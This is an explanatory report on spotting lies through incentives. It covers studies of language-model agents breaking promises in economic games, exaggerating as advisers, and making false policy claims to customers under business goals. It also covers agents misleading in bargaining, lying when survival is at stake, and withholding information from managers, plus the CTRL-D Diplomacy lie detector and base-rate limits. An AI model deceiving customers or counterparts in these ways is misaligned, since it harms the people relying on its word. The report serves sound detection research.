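In one of the games, three players fish in a lake, and each can catch up to five fish. If the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose a model has promised to catch two fish and the others have promised to catch eight between them. If the model keeps its promise, the lake collapses. Catching one fish instead is a win-win deviation, since the model gets a fish and the lake survives, while catching none is altruistic, since only the others get fish.

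The models broke promises more often when they gained from it, and among profitable deviations they chose harmless ones about twice as often as harmful ones. This resembles Gneezy's finding that people lie less when the lie hurts someone. But the harmless and harmful rates are hard to compare because the two types of deviation occur in different games. In the public goods game and the Diner's Dilemma, where friends split a restaurant bill, a player can profit from breaking a promise only at the group's expense.

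The overall promise-breaking rate of 56.6 percent is hard to interpret on its own because Shi and colleagues assigned every possible combination of announcements, including promises that no sensible player would make. A player who ignored its promise and always took the best-paying action would break about half of the promises in the three games with two options and about five-sixths in the three games with six, for an average of 67 percent. GPT-5-mini broke promises at that rate, but so would a player who picked actions at random. Telling whether a model is following payoffs or ignoring them therefore requires looking at which promises it broke.

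Their results for three players show how well an incentive test would have worked on different models. In the public goods game, the test flags every promise to contribute any amount. In the El Farol Bar game, a player who goes to the bar gets 10 if fewer than half of the group go and loses 5 otherwise, while a player who stays home gets 0. The test flags a promise in this game if the player would get more by breaking it, assuming the others keep theirs.

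| Model | Public goods: flagged promises that the model broke | El Farol: flagged promises that the model broke | El Farol: broken promises that the test flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49% | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The test predicts GPT-5's behavior perfectly in both games, but every flag it raises against Qwen3-30B in the public goods game is a false alarm. In the bar game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B broke every promise, including the half that were worth keeping. Their expectations of the other players do not easily explain this, because each model made opposite choices in situations where the others had announced the same thing. However, the three-player bar game has only six distinct situations, so one different choice would change these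 results substantially.

The experiment measures promise-breaking, which is different from choosing to deceive. The researchers wrote the promises and presented them as the models' own announcements, so breaking one does not show that a model lied. GPT-5 contributed nothing after a promise of five tokens, but this does not show that it would have promised five tokens to get the others to contribute. The word "actual" in the prompt may also have suggested that the action could differ from the announcement.

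Shi and colleagues assigned the promises so that every model would face the same temptations. They argue that a model that breaks assigned promises would probably break its own too. That is plausible, but there is some evidence that writing a message changes what a model does next. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models play ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. The agents switched actions between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them, and both players chose the cooperative action more often when they exchanged messages. The study did not measure whether the messages were honest, and the effect was large in two models and modest in the other two. Still, a model might keep a promise it wrote itself more often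 than one that a prompt attributes to it.

Shi and colleagues also report that for most broken promises, the model's reasoning does not acknowledge a change from what it announced. They had GPT-5.1 score the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises from 1, for no mention of the announcement, to 5, for strategic reasoning about it. Half scored 1, and another 4 percent scored 2, for mentioning the announcement without acknowledging a change. About 30 percent scored 3, for neutral phrases such as "changing mind", and 16 percent scored 4 or 5. Scores of 1 or 2 thus made up 54 percent of the total, but they were a majority for only four of the nine models. Their share was 89 percent for GPT-5-nano and 21 percent for Qwen3-235B.

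A model asked for "brief reasoning" may have left the promise out, so the omission is weak evidence that it overlooked the promise. If the finding is right, though, it favours tests based on payoffs over tests that search a model's reasoning for signs of a plan, because the reasoning of a model that calculates its best action and ignores what it announced would contain no such plan, yet its behaviour would be easy to predict from its incentives.

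### Advisers who add their bias to the truth

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the pump supplier's agent. Each model saw the true state (a number from 0 to 1), its own bias and both sides' payoff rules, then sent one short message. The four older models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The four newer ones, which all reason before answering, were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The full study included 39,569 messages. Llama broke the required format so often that the researchers left it out of the pooled results.

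In equilibrium, such a sender would reveal only which of a few broad intervals the number lies in. The models instead sent a precise figure, typically the truth plus their bias. With a bias of zero, they reported the number exactly. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of their figures were within 0.002 of the truth plus 0.01. This held across three versions of the prompt, including one with a statement that accurate and honest communication was important.

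These messages are very informative, because anyone who knows the bias can subtract it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about the number each set of messages removed:

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Average for the models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 96% | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 33% | 91% | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 22% | 85% | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 18% | 82% | 4.5 |

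People also reveal more in this game than they would in equilibrium, but the models' pattern is unusually regular. In Crawford's terms, the models behave like senders who think one step ahead and expect the receiver to believe them. This is close to the ideal case for an incentive test because the models' exaggeration follows the payoffs almost exactly.

It is less clear whether such a figure is a lie, because a bare number could be a false statement of the size or a sincere recommendation of what to order. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that the sender gains nothing by exaggerating, but their calculation assumes a receiver who has learned to subtract the exaggeration. If the receiver believed every figure, the sender could get everything it wants by exaggerating.

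The researchers then told each model how many intervals the equilibrium has, to test whether it could play the strategic version. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent, and the four older models almost never did.

As a check, the researchers repeated this with a prompt that gave an interval count that is impossible at the given bias. In 9 to 35 percent of its messages, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false hint and stated an interval from the true equilibrium. No other model did so in more than 2 percent. Gemini had apparently worked out the equilibrium at least some of the time. GPT-5.5 may also have worked it out, or it may have fitted a familiar formula to whatever number the prompt supplied.

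None of the models adopted the intervals without the hint, and the sender's loss was lower without it in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. A supplier that reveals the size to a buyer who can undo the exaggeration has a smaller average loss than one that plays the equilibrium. The experiment therefore can't show whether these models hold back from strategic vagueness or just had no reason to use it. To find out, researchers would need a game in which vagueness reduces the sender's loss.

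An error in the analysis nearly reversed these findings. The original program took the first number in each message and converted it to an estimate of the state. This worked for plain numbers such as "0.52". But when models had the hint, some wrote "Interval 7" and others "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]". The program read these as 7 and 0.51 and put both on the same scale. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated an interval from the correct seven-part equilibrium in 80 percent of its messages, but the program's estimate was that it distinguished only two intervals and conveyed 17 percent of the information. After the researchers decoded each format separately, the estimates rose to six intervals and 54 percent.

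They also added a check that involves no estimation. It searches the text for a stated interval and tests whether that interval is one of the correct ones. Any incentive test faces the same danger at its first step, when a program extracts the claim from the message. If the program misreads the claim, it can make an informative sender look evasive, and the later calculations will not reveal the mistake.

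### Customer service, bargaining and markets

These games are simple, and their prompts state the payoffs. Real agents more often face a conflict between a customer's interest and a company's. The benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reproduces this conflict in eight customer-service settings, including refunds, security deposits and debt collection. In a typical case, a shop's written policy entitles a customer to a refund to their card, but the shop would prefer to keep the money.

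Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the policy says. They count the conversation only if the model answers correctly, which greatly reduces the risk of mistaking ignorance for a lie. The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three conditions: a private business goal that never mentions lying, an explicit order to deny the claim, or no conflicting goal. An incentive test relies on the difference between the first and last conditions, which is how much more often the model makes false claims when it has something to gain.

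The 18 models include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When given only the business goal, some rarely made false claims, while others did so in several of the eight settings. An explicit order to deceive raised the rate substantially for most models. So even if a buyer knew that an agent was aware of the truth and that its employer would profit from a false denial, the buyer could not tell how likely the agent was to make one.

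In bargaining, misleading claims are common even when they bring no advantage. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, sellers knew the buyer's price limit, but buyers did not know the seller's. The sellers misled the buyers, yet the buyers got 58 to 70 percent of the gains from trade, depending on the model. The buyers opened with tough offers, and the sellers gave way. When the researchers blocked written messages between GPT-5.2 agents, the buyers' advantage shrank by about half, so the sellers' messages evidently did not help the sellers. A seller's poor result is therefore not evidence that it was honest.

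Training on profit can make a model less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to earn as much as possible, without rewarding deception itself. On their honesty scale from 0 to 4, its score fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when they trained it as a seller. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. In the customer-service benchmark, however, training models on rewards that favoured the business did not raise their rate of lying by more than chance could explain. The tasks and the training differed too much to say why the results differed. A platform that fine-tunes an agent on sales should measure its honesty again afterwards.

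There is less evidence about whole marketplaces. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs reputation penalties for marketplace agents, calls it a recurring finding that agents behave worse once honesty and payoff diverge. *Toolflation* (2026) concerns markets for software tools, where seller agents spontaneously tailor their text to the AI systems that choose among the tools, distorting the market.

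In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game declared what they intended to do. The declarations helped the group coordinate, but some agents also used them to mislead their neighbours without being told to. They lied more when the prompt explicitly permitted deception. Showing agents one another's past actions made the lies less effective, as expected if agents take a sender's record into account. The agents almost never committed the worst kind of lie in the game, a betrayal the study calls backstabbing.

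An agent can also deceive by saying nothing. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) simulates a trading firm run entirely by copies of Llama-3.3-70B. Each trader privately receives a hint about the market and decides whether to pass it on to a colleague. A manager then sees only what the traders say they did. The study counts a trader as dishonest for misreporting a position or for withholding a hint that would have raised the firm's value. An incentive test that examines messages one at a time would miss the withheld hint, although evaluators might be able to use the payoffs to decide where to look for one.

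### Measuring the rate for a particular model and setting

The same incentive to lie can affect models very differently. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models choose an object and answer questions about it, as in 20 Questions. To catch lies, they split the conversation into parallel copies, asked about a different object in each, and checked whether the model answered no in every copy, which meant it had denied the object it chose. In a neutral version, the models followed the rules. When the prompt made the model's survival depend on the game, Qwen-3-235B lied in 42 percent of cases, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27 percent and GPT-4o in none.

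Differences of this size change what a buyer should do. Suppose, for illustration, that sellers of bad pumps lied at these rates and that half of all pumps were sound. The chance that a seller who says "it is sound" is lying would be 30 percent for the first model, 21 percent for the second and zero for the third. If inspection is worthwhile only when that chance is above 25 percent, the buyer should inspect only the pumps that the first model sells. A buyer who relied on the average of the three models would make the wrong decision for at least one of them.

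Mismatch rates also depend on the prompt. When Taylor and Bergen reminded the models that lying is wrong, GPT-4 Turbo stopped producing mismatches, but Llama 3 70B still produced them at a fairly high rate. In a follow-up test, they told Llama 3 70B explicitly what the other player knew, and its mismatches in Matching Pennies fell significantly. But in the adviser experiment, asking for honesty made almost no difference to how much the messages revealed. A buyer usually cannot read the other side's prompt, so even a good measurement of the underlying model may not apply to the agent the buyer is dealing with.

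The models' age is another problem. Taylor and Bergen's newest models are from 2025, as are most of Shi and colleagues' models. The figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3 come from the adviser experiment. None of the rates given here is for a model released after the summer of 2026. These experiments can't show whether newer models follow their payoffs more closely, as they might if the link with reasoning ability holds, or lie less because their developers trained them to be honest.

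A platform that hosts supplier agents could measure the rate itself, since it can often run the same model with the same instructions. For the claim "last unit", it could proceed as follows:

1. Give the agent a warehouse with forty pumps and ask it, with no buyer present, how many there are.
2. Have it sell to a buyer who would pay $20 more for the last pump.
3. Repeat the sale with a buyer who has already agreed to a fixed price, so that the lie gains nothing.
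4. Read the messages themselves as well as any program's summary of them.
5. Compare how often the agent falsely claims scarcity in the two kinds of sale.

With 144 sales of each kind, chance alone could produce a gap of about ten percentage points. If the agent lies in 40 percent of the sales where its incentives favor lying and 5 percent of the others, the platform can be confident that incentives matter, and it can use 40 percent as L for similar sales. If the agent lies in 20 percent of both, the platform can't use the incentive to decide which claims to doubt. The platform should repeat the measurement whenever the supplier changes the model or its instructions.

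## Building a detector and scoring it on the game of Diplomacy

To score an incentive test properly, researchers need messages whose senders have admitted which ones were lies, and payoffs that a program can estimate. The board game Diplomacy offers both. Seven players each control a country on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 marked cities, called supply centers. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. One player's army can support another's, so players spend much of the negotiation asking for support and promising to give it.

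These promises are cheap talk, since the rules don't bind anyone to them, but they are unusually easy to test. "My army in Tyrolia will move to Munich" refers to one of a limited number of legal orders, and everyone can see at the end of the turn whether the army moved. The recipient has to choose its own orders before it finds out. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Italy makes this promise falsely to France. France believes it, fails to defend Burgundy, and loses Burgundy and later Marseilles to Germany.

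In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues collected the messages from twelve games and had senders mark which were lies and recipients mark which they suspected. Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9 percent. In one exchange, Russia told Turkey that it would move an army from Ukraine to Galicia and asked for support there. Turkey sincerely agreed, but Russia had marked its own message as a lie. These labels show what the sender believed at the time, which a record of broken promises does not.

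Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies by keywords. Only 286 contained words about moves, such as "support", "attack" or "convoy". In a few dozen, the player professed friendship, made a false excuse or withheld information. The other 459 fitted no category, including "I can settle for survival. Deal." The keywords are crude, but the counts suggest that a test of promised moves can directly address only about a third of the lies in these games.

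### From a message to three numbers

Wongkamjan and colleagues call their detector CTRL-D, for "Counterfactual RL against Deception". RL is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and "counterfactual" refers to comparing moves that the players might make. The detector first works out what the sender is proposing. In the paper's main example, Austria writes to Italy, "Turkey will definitely attack me in Serbia, please support hold!" A program translates this into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who is to do what to whom, and then into game orders. The orders are for Italy to support the Austrian army in Serbia and for that army to stay where it is.

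CTRL-D then estimates what these moves are worth to each player, using the value function of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero's average score in 40 online games against people was 25.8 percent, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4 percent. Cicero's estimates are therefore probably better than most players' guesses.

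The function predicts each player's final score. When a game ends in a draw, one common scoring system gives each player a share based on the square of its supply centers. Three players with 16, 10 and 8 centers would get 61, 24 and 15 percent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give a simple form of the rule for learning such predictions through self-play, in a version of the game without talk:

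V(s) ← (1 − α) · V(s) + α · (r + γ · average value of the next positions)

V(s) is the current estimate for position s, r is any reward received this turn, γ is the weight on the future, and α sets how far each correction goes. Suppose the current estimate is 0.20, the estimates for the likely next positions average 0.26, and there is no reward yet. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the new estimate is 0.206. Diplomacy has too many positions to list, so a neural network stores the estimates and adjusts them in small steps. To value a set of orders, the program works out the position they would produce and looks up the estimate for it.

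A program that learns only by playing copies of itself can adapt to partners who don't behave like people. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues found that such a program did poorly in games with several human players, even without dialogue. They therefore penalized Cicero during training for straying too far from human play. Human behavior matters for a lie detector too, because the value of an alliance depends on what people usually do next.

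CTRL-D uses these estimates to calculate three quantities. Let A be the move that the sender requests and B the move that it promises. Let A′ be what the recipient would otherwise do, which CTRL-D takes from Cicero's predictions, and B′ a move that the sender might make instead of keeping its promise. The value to the recipient is u_R, and the value to the sender is u_S:

Bait = u_R(A, B) − u_R(A′, B)

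Switch = u_R(A, B) − u_R(A, B′)

Edge = u_S(A, B′) − u_S(A′, B′)

Bait is what the recipient gains by agreeing if the sender is sincere. Switch is what the recipient loses if it agrees and the sender then breaks the promise. Edge is what the sender gains from the recipient's agreement if the sender breaks the promise.

For Austria's request, the published values are about 0.054 for Bait, 0.102 for Switch and 0.011 for Edge. The estimates in this table are invented to produce the same differences:

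| Italy's move | Austria's move | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Serbia | Stays in Serbia | 0.200 | 0.070 |
| Attacks Vienna | Stays in Serbia | 0.146 | not needed |
| Supports Serbia | Attacks Trieste | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| Attacks Vienna | Attacks Trieste | not needed | 0.080 |

If Austria is sincere, Italy gets 0.200 by helping and 0.146 by attacking Vienna, so Bait is 0.054. If Italy helps and Austria attacks Trieste, where the Italian army is, Italy gets 0.098 instead of 0.200, so Switch is 0.102. A treacherous Austria gets 0.091 if Italy helps and 0.080 if Italy attacks Vienna, so Edge is 0.011. The offer is attractive to Italy, dangerous if false and useful to a liar, which is the pattern Wongkamjan and colleagues call "too good to be true".

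None of the three is Austria's deception incentive, though. That would compare attacking Trieste with keeping the promise when Italy helps in both cases:

deception incentive = u_S(A, B′) − u_S(A, B) = 0.091 − 0.070 = 0.021

If keeping the promise were worth 0.110 to Austria instead of 0.070, the deception incentive would be −0.019. Austria would then do better to keep its word, but Bait, Switch and Edge would not change. Edge measures the benefit of being believed, and a sincere sender may want to be believed just as much, as with the supplier's promise of Friday delivery. Leaving out the deception incentive may matter less if Cicero predicts that B′ is likely, since its predictions favour profitable moves. But the incentive could be calculated from the value function, and it seems an obvious fourth number to add.

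The last step combines Bait, Switch and Edge with the wording of the message. BERT, a language model, converts the message into a list of numbers. A small neural network takes this list and the three values and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the message is to be a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues had very little data for learning how people lie. They trained the network on 344 messages that experts had annotated by hand, including 59 lies and 28 proposals, and on about 1,500 more that the parsing program had processed.

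### Twenty flags in a thousand messages

The main test used 1,000 other messages from the same games, of which 80 were lies. CTRL-D had a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.238. Since 0.238 × 80 is 19, it caught 19 lies, and since 19 is 95 percent of 20, it raised 20 flags:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 19 | 61 | 80 |
| Honest messages | 1 | 919 | 920 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

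The precision of 0.950 is based on only 20 flagged messages, and one more false alarm would have reduced it to 0.905. With so small a sample, the true precision on messages like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to almost 1, and the true recall anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.35.

Wongkamjan and colleagues compared CTRL-D with two methods based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Both methods gave the model the message, the positions on the board and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender. In the first, called direct judgment, the model simply decided whether the message was deceptive. In the second, called alignment judgment, it checked the predicted orders one by one against the message, and the method raised a flag if at least as many orders conflicted with the message as agreed with it. The numbers of flags here follow from the published scores:

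| Method | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 20 | 19 | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Alignment judgment | 34 | 5 | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Direct judgment | 455 | 43 | 0.095 | 0.551 |

Direct judgment found more than half of the lies, but only by flagging nearly half of all messages. Its precision was 9.5 percent, barely above the 8 percent or so that random flagging would have achieved. Some of the 412 false alarms came from misreadings. In one case, France truthfully told another player about a supporting move in the western Mediterranean, and Cicero predicted that a French army in Munich would hold. The model misread that prediction as an attack on Germany and flagged France's message as a contradiction.

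A more basic weakness of alignment judgment is that a player usually has many reasonable orders to choose from, and Cicero predicts only one of them. If Cicero predicts that an army will hold and the player promises to move it, the player may just have a different plan. The method also ignores the stakes, so a harmless change of route counts as much as an attack on an ally. CTRL-D estimates how much the moves are worth to each side, which is closer to what an incentive test needs.

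The players did not detect lies very well either. When recipients suspected a lie, they were right 25.2 percent of the time, and they caught 20.3 percent of the lies. A neural network from Peskov and colleagues, which used the conversation and each player's strength on the board, was right 26.3 percent of the time when it flagged a lie and caught 17.1 percent of the lies. CTRL-D caught roughly the same share of lies as the players did, but made far fewer false accusations.

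### How much the payoffs contribute

Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report results for a version of their classifier that uses only the text, so it is unknown how much of this improvement comes from adding Bait, Switch and Edge, which rely on Cicero's payoff estimates.

They do report two simple rules that use the payoffs alone. One flags a message if all three values exceed set thresholds, and it had a precision of 0.140 and a recall of 0.429. The other adds the values up with different weights, and it had a precision of 0.250 and a recall of 0.214. These results come from preliminary experiments, apparently on a different set of messages, because no whole number of lies out of 80 gives either recall, while 6 and 3 out of 14 give 0.429 and 0.214. If the set was that small, the results are weak evidence of how well the payoffs work by themselves.

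Even if the comparison were fair, it would leave several explanations open. Most of the useful information may be in the text. The text and the payoffs may be informative only together, for example because a tempting offer is more suspicious when worded in certain ways. Or the neural network may combine the three values better than a simple sum can. The text clearly matters a good deal, because when Wongkamjan and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger text model, precision fell to 0.767 and recall rose to 0.413. These scores are consistent with 33 correct flags out of 43.

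Outside evidence suggests that a message's text and a few facts about the game are not enough to detect lies. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for the same dataset that doesn't use payoff estimates. It combines BERT with counts of pronouns and hedging words, a measure of sentiment, and game facts such as the season and the difference in score between the players. Its training treats messages that nobody marked as lies as unlabelled rather than honest.

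Kuwar and colleagues measure success with a macro F1 score, and theirs was 0.60. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for honest messages. CTRL-D's published F1 of 0.380 looks much worse, but it covers only lies. The counts above give CTRL-D an F1 of 0.967 for honest messages, so its macro F1 would be about 0.67. This is only weak evidence that payoffs help, because the two detectors differ in their training and in the selection of messages used to score them.

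Researchers could run a cleaner experiment with little extra work. They could train the same network three times, with the text alone, with the payoffs alone and with both, and test all three on the same messages. They could also shuffle the payoff values among the messages. If precision stayed near 0.95 after the shuffle, the payoffs would have contributed little or nothing.

### The lies it missed and the promise it doubted

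Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could turn into orders. In an earlier version of the paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues say that all 41 fell outside the category of lies about moves. Kuwar and colleagues quote a lie like this, in which Italy writes, "We're friends, right?" and then says that all its messages have been truthful. This is a report about Italy's attitude and past honesty. Applying an incentive test to a report requires knowing what the recipient would do if it believed the message. This message doesn't specify any move from which to calculate that, so the classifier can use only the wording.

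The parser had made mistakes in the other 20. Wongkamjan and colleagues corrected these by hand and ran the detector again. Recall rose to 0.300, or 24 of the 80 lies, and precision was 0.960, which is consistent with 25 flags and one false alarm. The corrections recovered only five lies, so better parsing would help, but about 15 lies went undetected even when the detector had the right moves. Cicero's estimates may have shown no gain from some of these lies.

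Wongkamjan and colleagues also report a test restricted to messages with explicit proposals, where precision was 0.868 and recall was 0.413. This test probably used different messages from the main test. Removing the main test's 41 lies without proposals would leave at most 39, and catching any number of 39 or fewer lies can't give a recall of 0.413. The scores fit 33 lies caught out of 80. The result still supports the idea that the detector does better when a message names moves, but it can't show how many of the main test's misses came from vague wording.

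The one false alarm was a message from Germany to Russia. Austria had asked Germany to help put pressure on Warsaw, and Germany told Russia that it didn't intend to help. Germany recommended that Russia move into Galicia and promised not to interfere, as long as Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its promise.

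We should expect this kind of mistake from a test that assumes everyone lies when it pays. Germany's player may have disliked lying, or may have wanted Russia's trust in later turns. Cicero's value function is poorly suited to measuring the second motive because it ignores dialogue. It estimates how a German attack would change the position, regardless of whether the attack would break a promise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of a game. A detector that uses Cicero's estimates will therefore tend to overstate the gain from betrayal when other players remember who has lied to them.

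### A larger test with different labels

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried the detector on a much larger collection from the website webDiplomacy, with about 40,000 games and 13 million messages. No one had marked the lies in these games, so the researchers ran the detectors first and then had human reviewers check the flagged messages. Each reviewer read the earlier conversation and compared the sender's commitment with the orders the sender finally submitted.

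CTRL-D flagged 1.4 percent of the messages in this test, and the reviewers judged 72.7 percent of its flags to be correct. Alignment judgment flagged 6.6 percent, with a precision of 28.2 percent. Direct judgment flagged 41.3 percent, which was too many to check.

The drop from 0.950 to 0.727 is hard to interpret because the labels mean different things. In the first dataset, a lie is a message that its sender called a lie, while in the second it is in effect a promise that the sender did not carry out. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an earlier study of Cicero, points out that a broken commitment can be a lie but that many lies are not broken commitments. The reviewers would have counted a flag as correct if a player promised support in good faith and then switched plans after hearing from someone else, and as wrong if a player lied about an order but then decided to carry it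 out. The true share of lies among the flagged messages could therefore be higher or lower than 72.7 percent.

Since the reviewers checked only flagged messages, this test doesn't measure recall directly. Correct flags made up about 1 percent of all messages (1.4 percent × 0.727), so if 5 percent of messages were deceptive, as in the smaller dataset, CTRL-D would have caught roughly a fifth of the lies. False alarms made up about 0.4 percent of all messages, so roughly 0.4 percent of honest messages would have triggered one. In the first test, the rate was 1 in 920, or 0.11 percent. A single false alarm is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

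### Why a flag means less when lies are rare

A precision of 0.950 applies only to a group of messages in which 8 percent are lies. In the twelve games as a whole the share was 4.9 percent, and in other settings it may be far lower. Suppose CTRL-D still caught 23.8 percent of lies and wrongly flagged 0.11 percent of honest messages. For every 100,000 messages, it would give these results:

| Base rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision | Precision if 0.4% of honest messages trigger a flag |
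|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1,900 | 100 | 95% | 84% |
| 5% | 1,188 | 103 | 92% | 76% |
| 1% | 238 | 108 | 69% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 109 | 18% | 6% |

Across the rows, the number of lies falls by a factor of 80, but the number of false alarms barely changes because almost all messages are honest in every row.

Lie detection with people has the same problem. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the number of errors a test makes depends on its accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and the base rate. In an appendix on screening for spies and terrorists, the National Academies consider a population in which at most 1 person in 1,000 is a major security risk. Even on optimistic assumptions about the polygraph, they expect at least hundreds of honest people to fail the test for every spy or terrorist who is caught.

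Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) concerns agents that an attacker has taken over. One of its detectors scores a randomly chosen hijacked run higher than a randomly chosen normal run about 88 percent of the time. But if 2 percent of runs were hijacked, only 7.6 percent of the detector's alerts would be correct, and if 0.1 percent were hijacked, only 0.4 percent would be.

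The same study shows that precision also depends on how closely the harmless cases resemble attacks. At a base rate of 2 percent, the detector's precision was 11.7 percent when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. In Diplomacy, the hard cases are honest promises that would be profitable to break, like Germany's. A platform whose sellers often stay honest when lying would be profitable would therefore see more false alarms than the table predicts, even if its base rate were known.

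Base rates can also differ between AI senders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had language models play the game and measured the share of promises each one broke over eight games, which is only a rough guide to how often it lied. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate and Kimi K2 the highest, and the rate had no clear relationship with model size.

### When to check a message

A flag becomes useful when the listener can do something about it. It might ask for evidence, consult a third party or prepare for betrayal. Checking is worthwhile if

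probability of deception × loss avoided > cost of checking

Dividing both sides by the loss avoided gives the threshold:

probability of deception > cost of checking ÷ loss avoided

Suppose Italy can guard Trieste with a spare army. Doing so lowers Italy's expected score by 0.010 whatever Austria does, but prevents the entire loss of 0.102 if Austria attacks. The threshold is 0.010 ÷ 0.102, or 9.8 percent. If the guard worked only half the time, it would prevent a loss of 0.051 on average, and the threshold would rise to 19.6 percent.

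At a base rate of 5 percent, Italy should guard against a message only if CTRL-D flags it, which raises the probability of a lie to about 92 percent. Without a flag, the probability falls only to 3.9 percent because the detector misses three-quarters of lies, so the absence of a flag is almost no reason to trust a message. If guarding reduced Italy's payoff by only 0.003, the threshold for guarding would be 2.9 percent, and Italy should guard with or without a flag. The detector changes Italy's decision only when the threshold is between 3.9 and 92 percent.

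Cicero does something similar without labelling any message as a lie. It predicts other players' moves based on the conversation and on whether a different move would benefit them. In one example, Cicero plays France, and England offers to leave the English Channel if France moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls its fleet back but keeps its armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable. It gets part of the benefit of a truce without deciding whether England is sincere.

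The threshold also affects which detector is better. The pump buyer pays $5 per check and saves $20 per lie caught, so the threshold is 25 percent. If the buyer's messages resembled the 1,000 in the main test, using CTRL-D would mean checking 20 messages and catching 19 lies, for a net gain of $280 (19 × $20 − 20 × $5). With the RoBERTa version, the buyer would check 43 messages and catch 33 lies, gaining $445 despite the lower precision. With direct judgment, the buyer would check 455 messages to catch 43 lies and lose $1,415.

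If only 1 percent of the messages were lies and the error rates stayed the same, the order of the first two would reverse. Per 1,000 messages, the original CTRL-D would gain about $30 and the RoBERTa version about $8. At 0.1 percent, even a message flagged by the original would not justify a $5 check, since it would have an 18 percent chance of being a lie. A buyer who knows the costs but not how common lies are can't tell which version to use, so it would help to check a random sample of messages first.

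Whether a flag justifies a check also depends on whose costs count. In an appendix on screening policy, the National Academies recommend comparing programs from a single viewpoint, and for security screening they choose society's rather than a particular agency's. The pump buyer's $5 does not include what an honest supplier loses while waiting for a stock count. If each check also costs the supplier $5, a marketplace that includes both sides' costs should count $10, which raises the threshold from 25 to 50 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, a flag from CTRL-D would pass both thresholds if its false-alarm rate is 0.11 percent. If its false-alarm rate is 0.4 percent, the flag would justify a check for the buyer but not for the marketplace.

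## How well people and language models judge once they know the incentives

A person or another language model will usually decide whether to act on a detector's flag. That judge might improve on the detector by combining the sender's payoffs with the rest of the conversation, or might do worse by giving weight to the wrong things. People judge honesty poorly from a speaker's words and manner alone. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Bond and DePaulo found that their average accuracy was 54 percent, where guessing would give 50. The best of 292 groups of judges reached 73 percent. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) tested whether people do better when they know what the speaker stands to gain.

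### Lying to escape a boring task

Thirty-two students each listed their favourite and least favourite high-school courses, then spent 15 minutes watching a clock, which students in pilot tests had found boring. On camera, a fellow student told each of them to describe one of the two courses and explained the consequences of claiming to like or dislike it. Half of the speakers could leave at once only by lying. A student describing a favourite course, for example, could leave by claiming to dislike it, but would have to watch the clock for another 15 minutes if they admitted to liking it. The other half could leave at once by telling the truth. All 32 gave the answer that let them leave.

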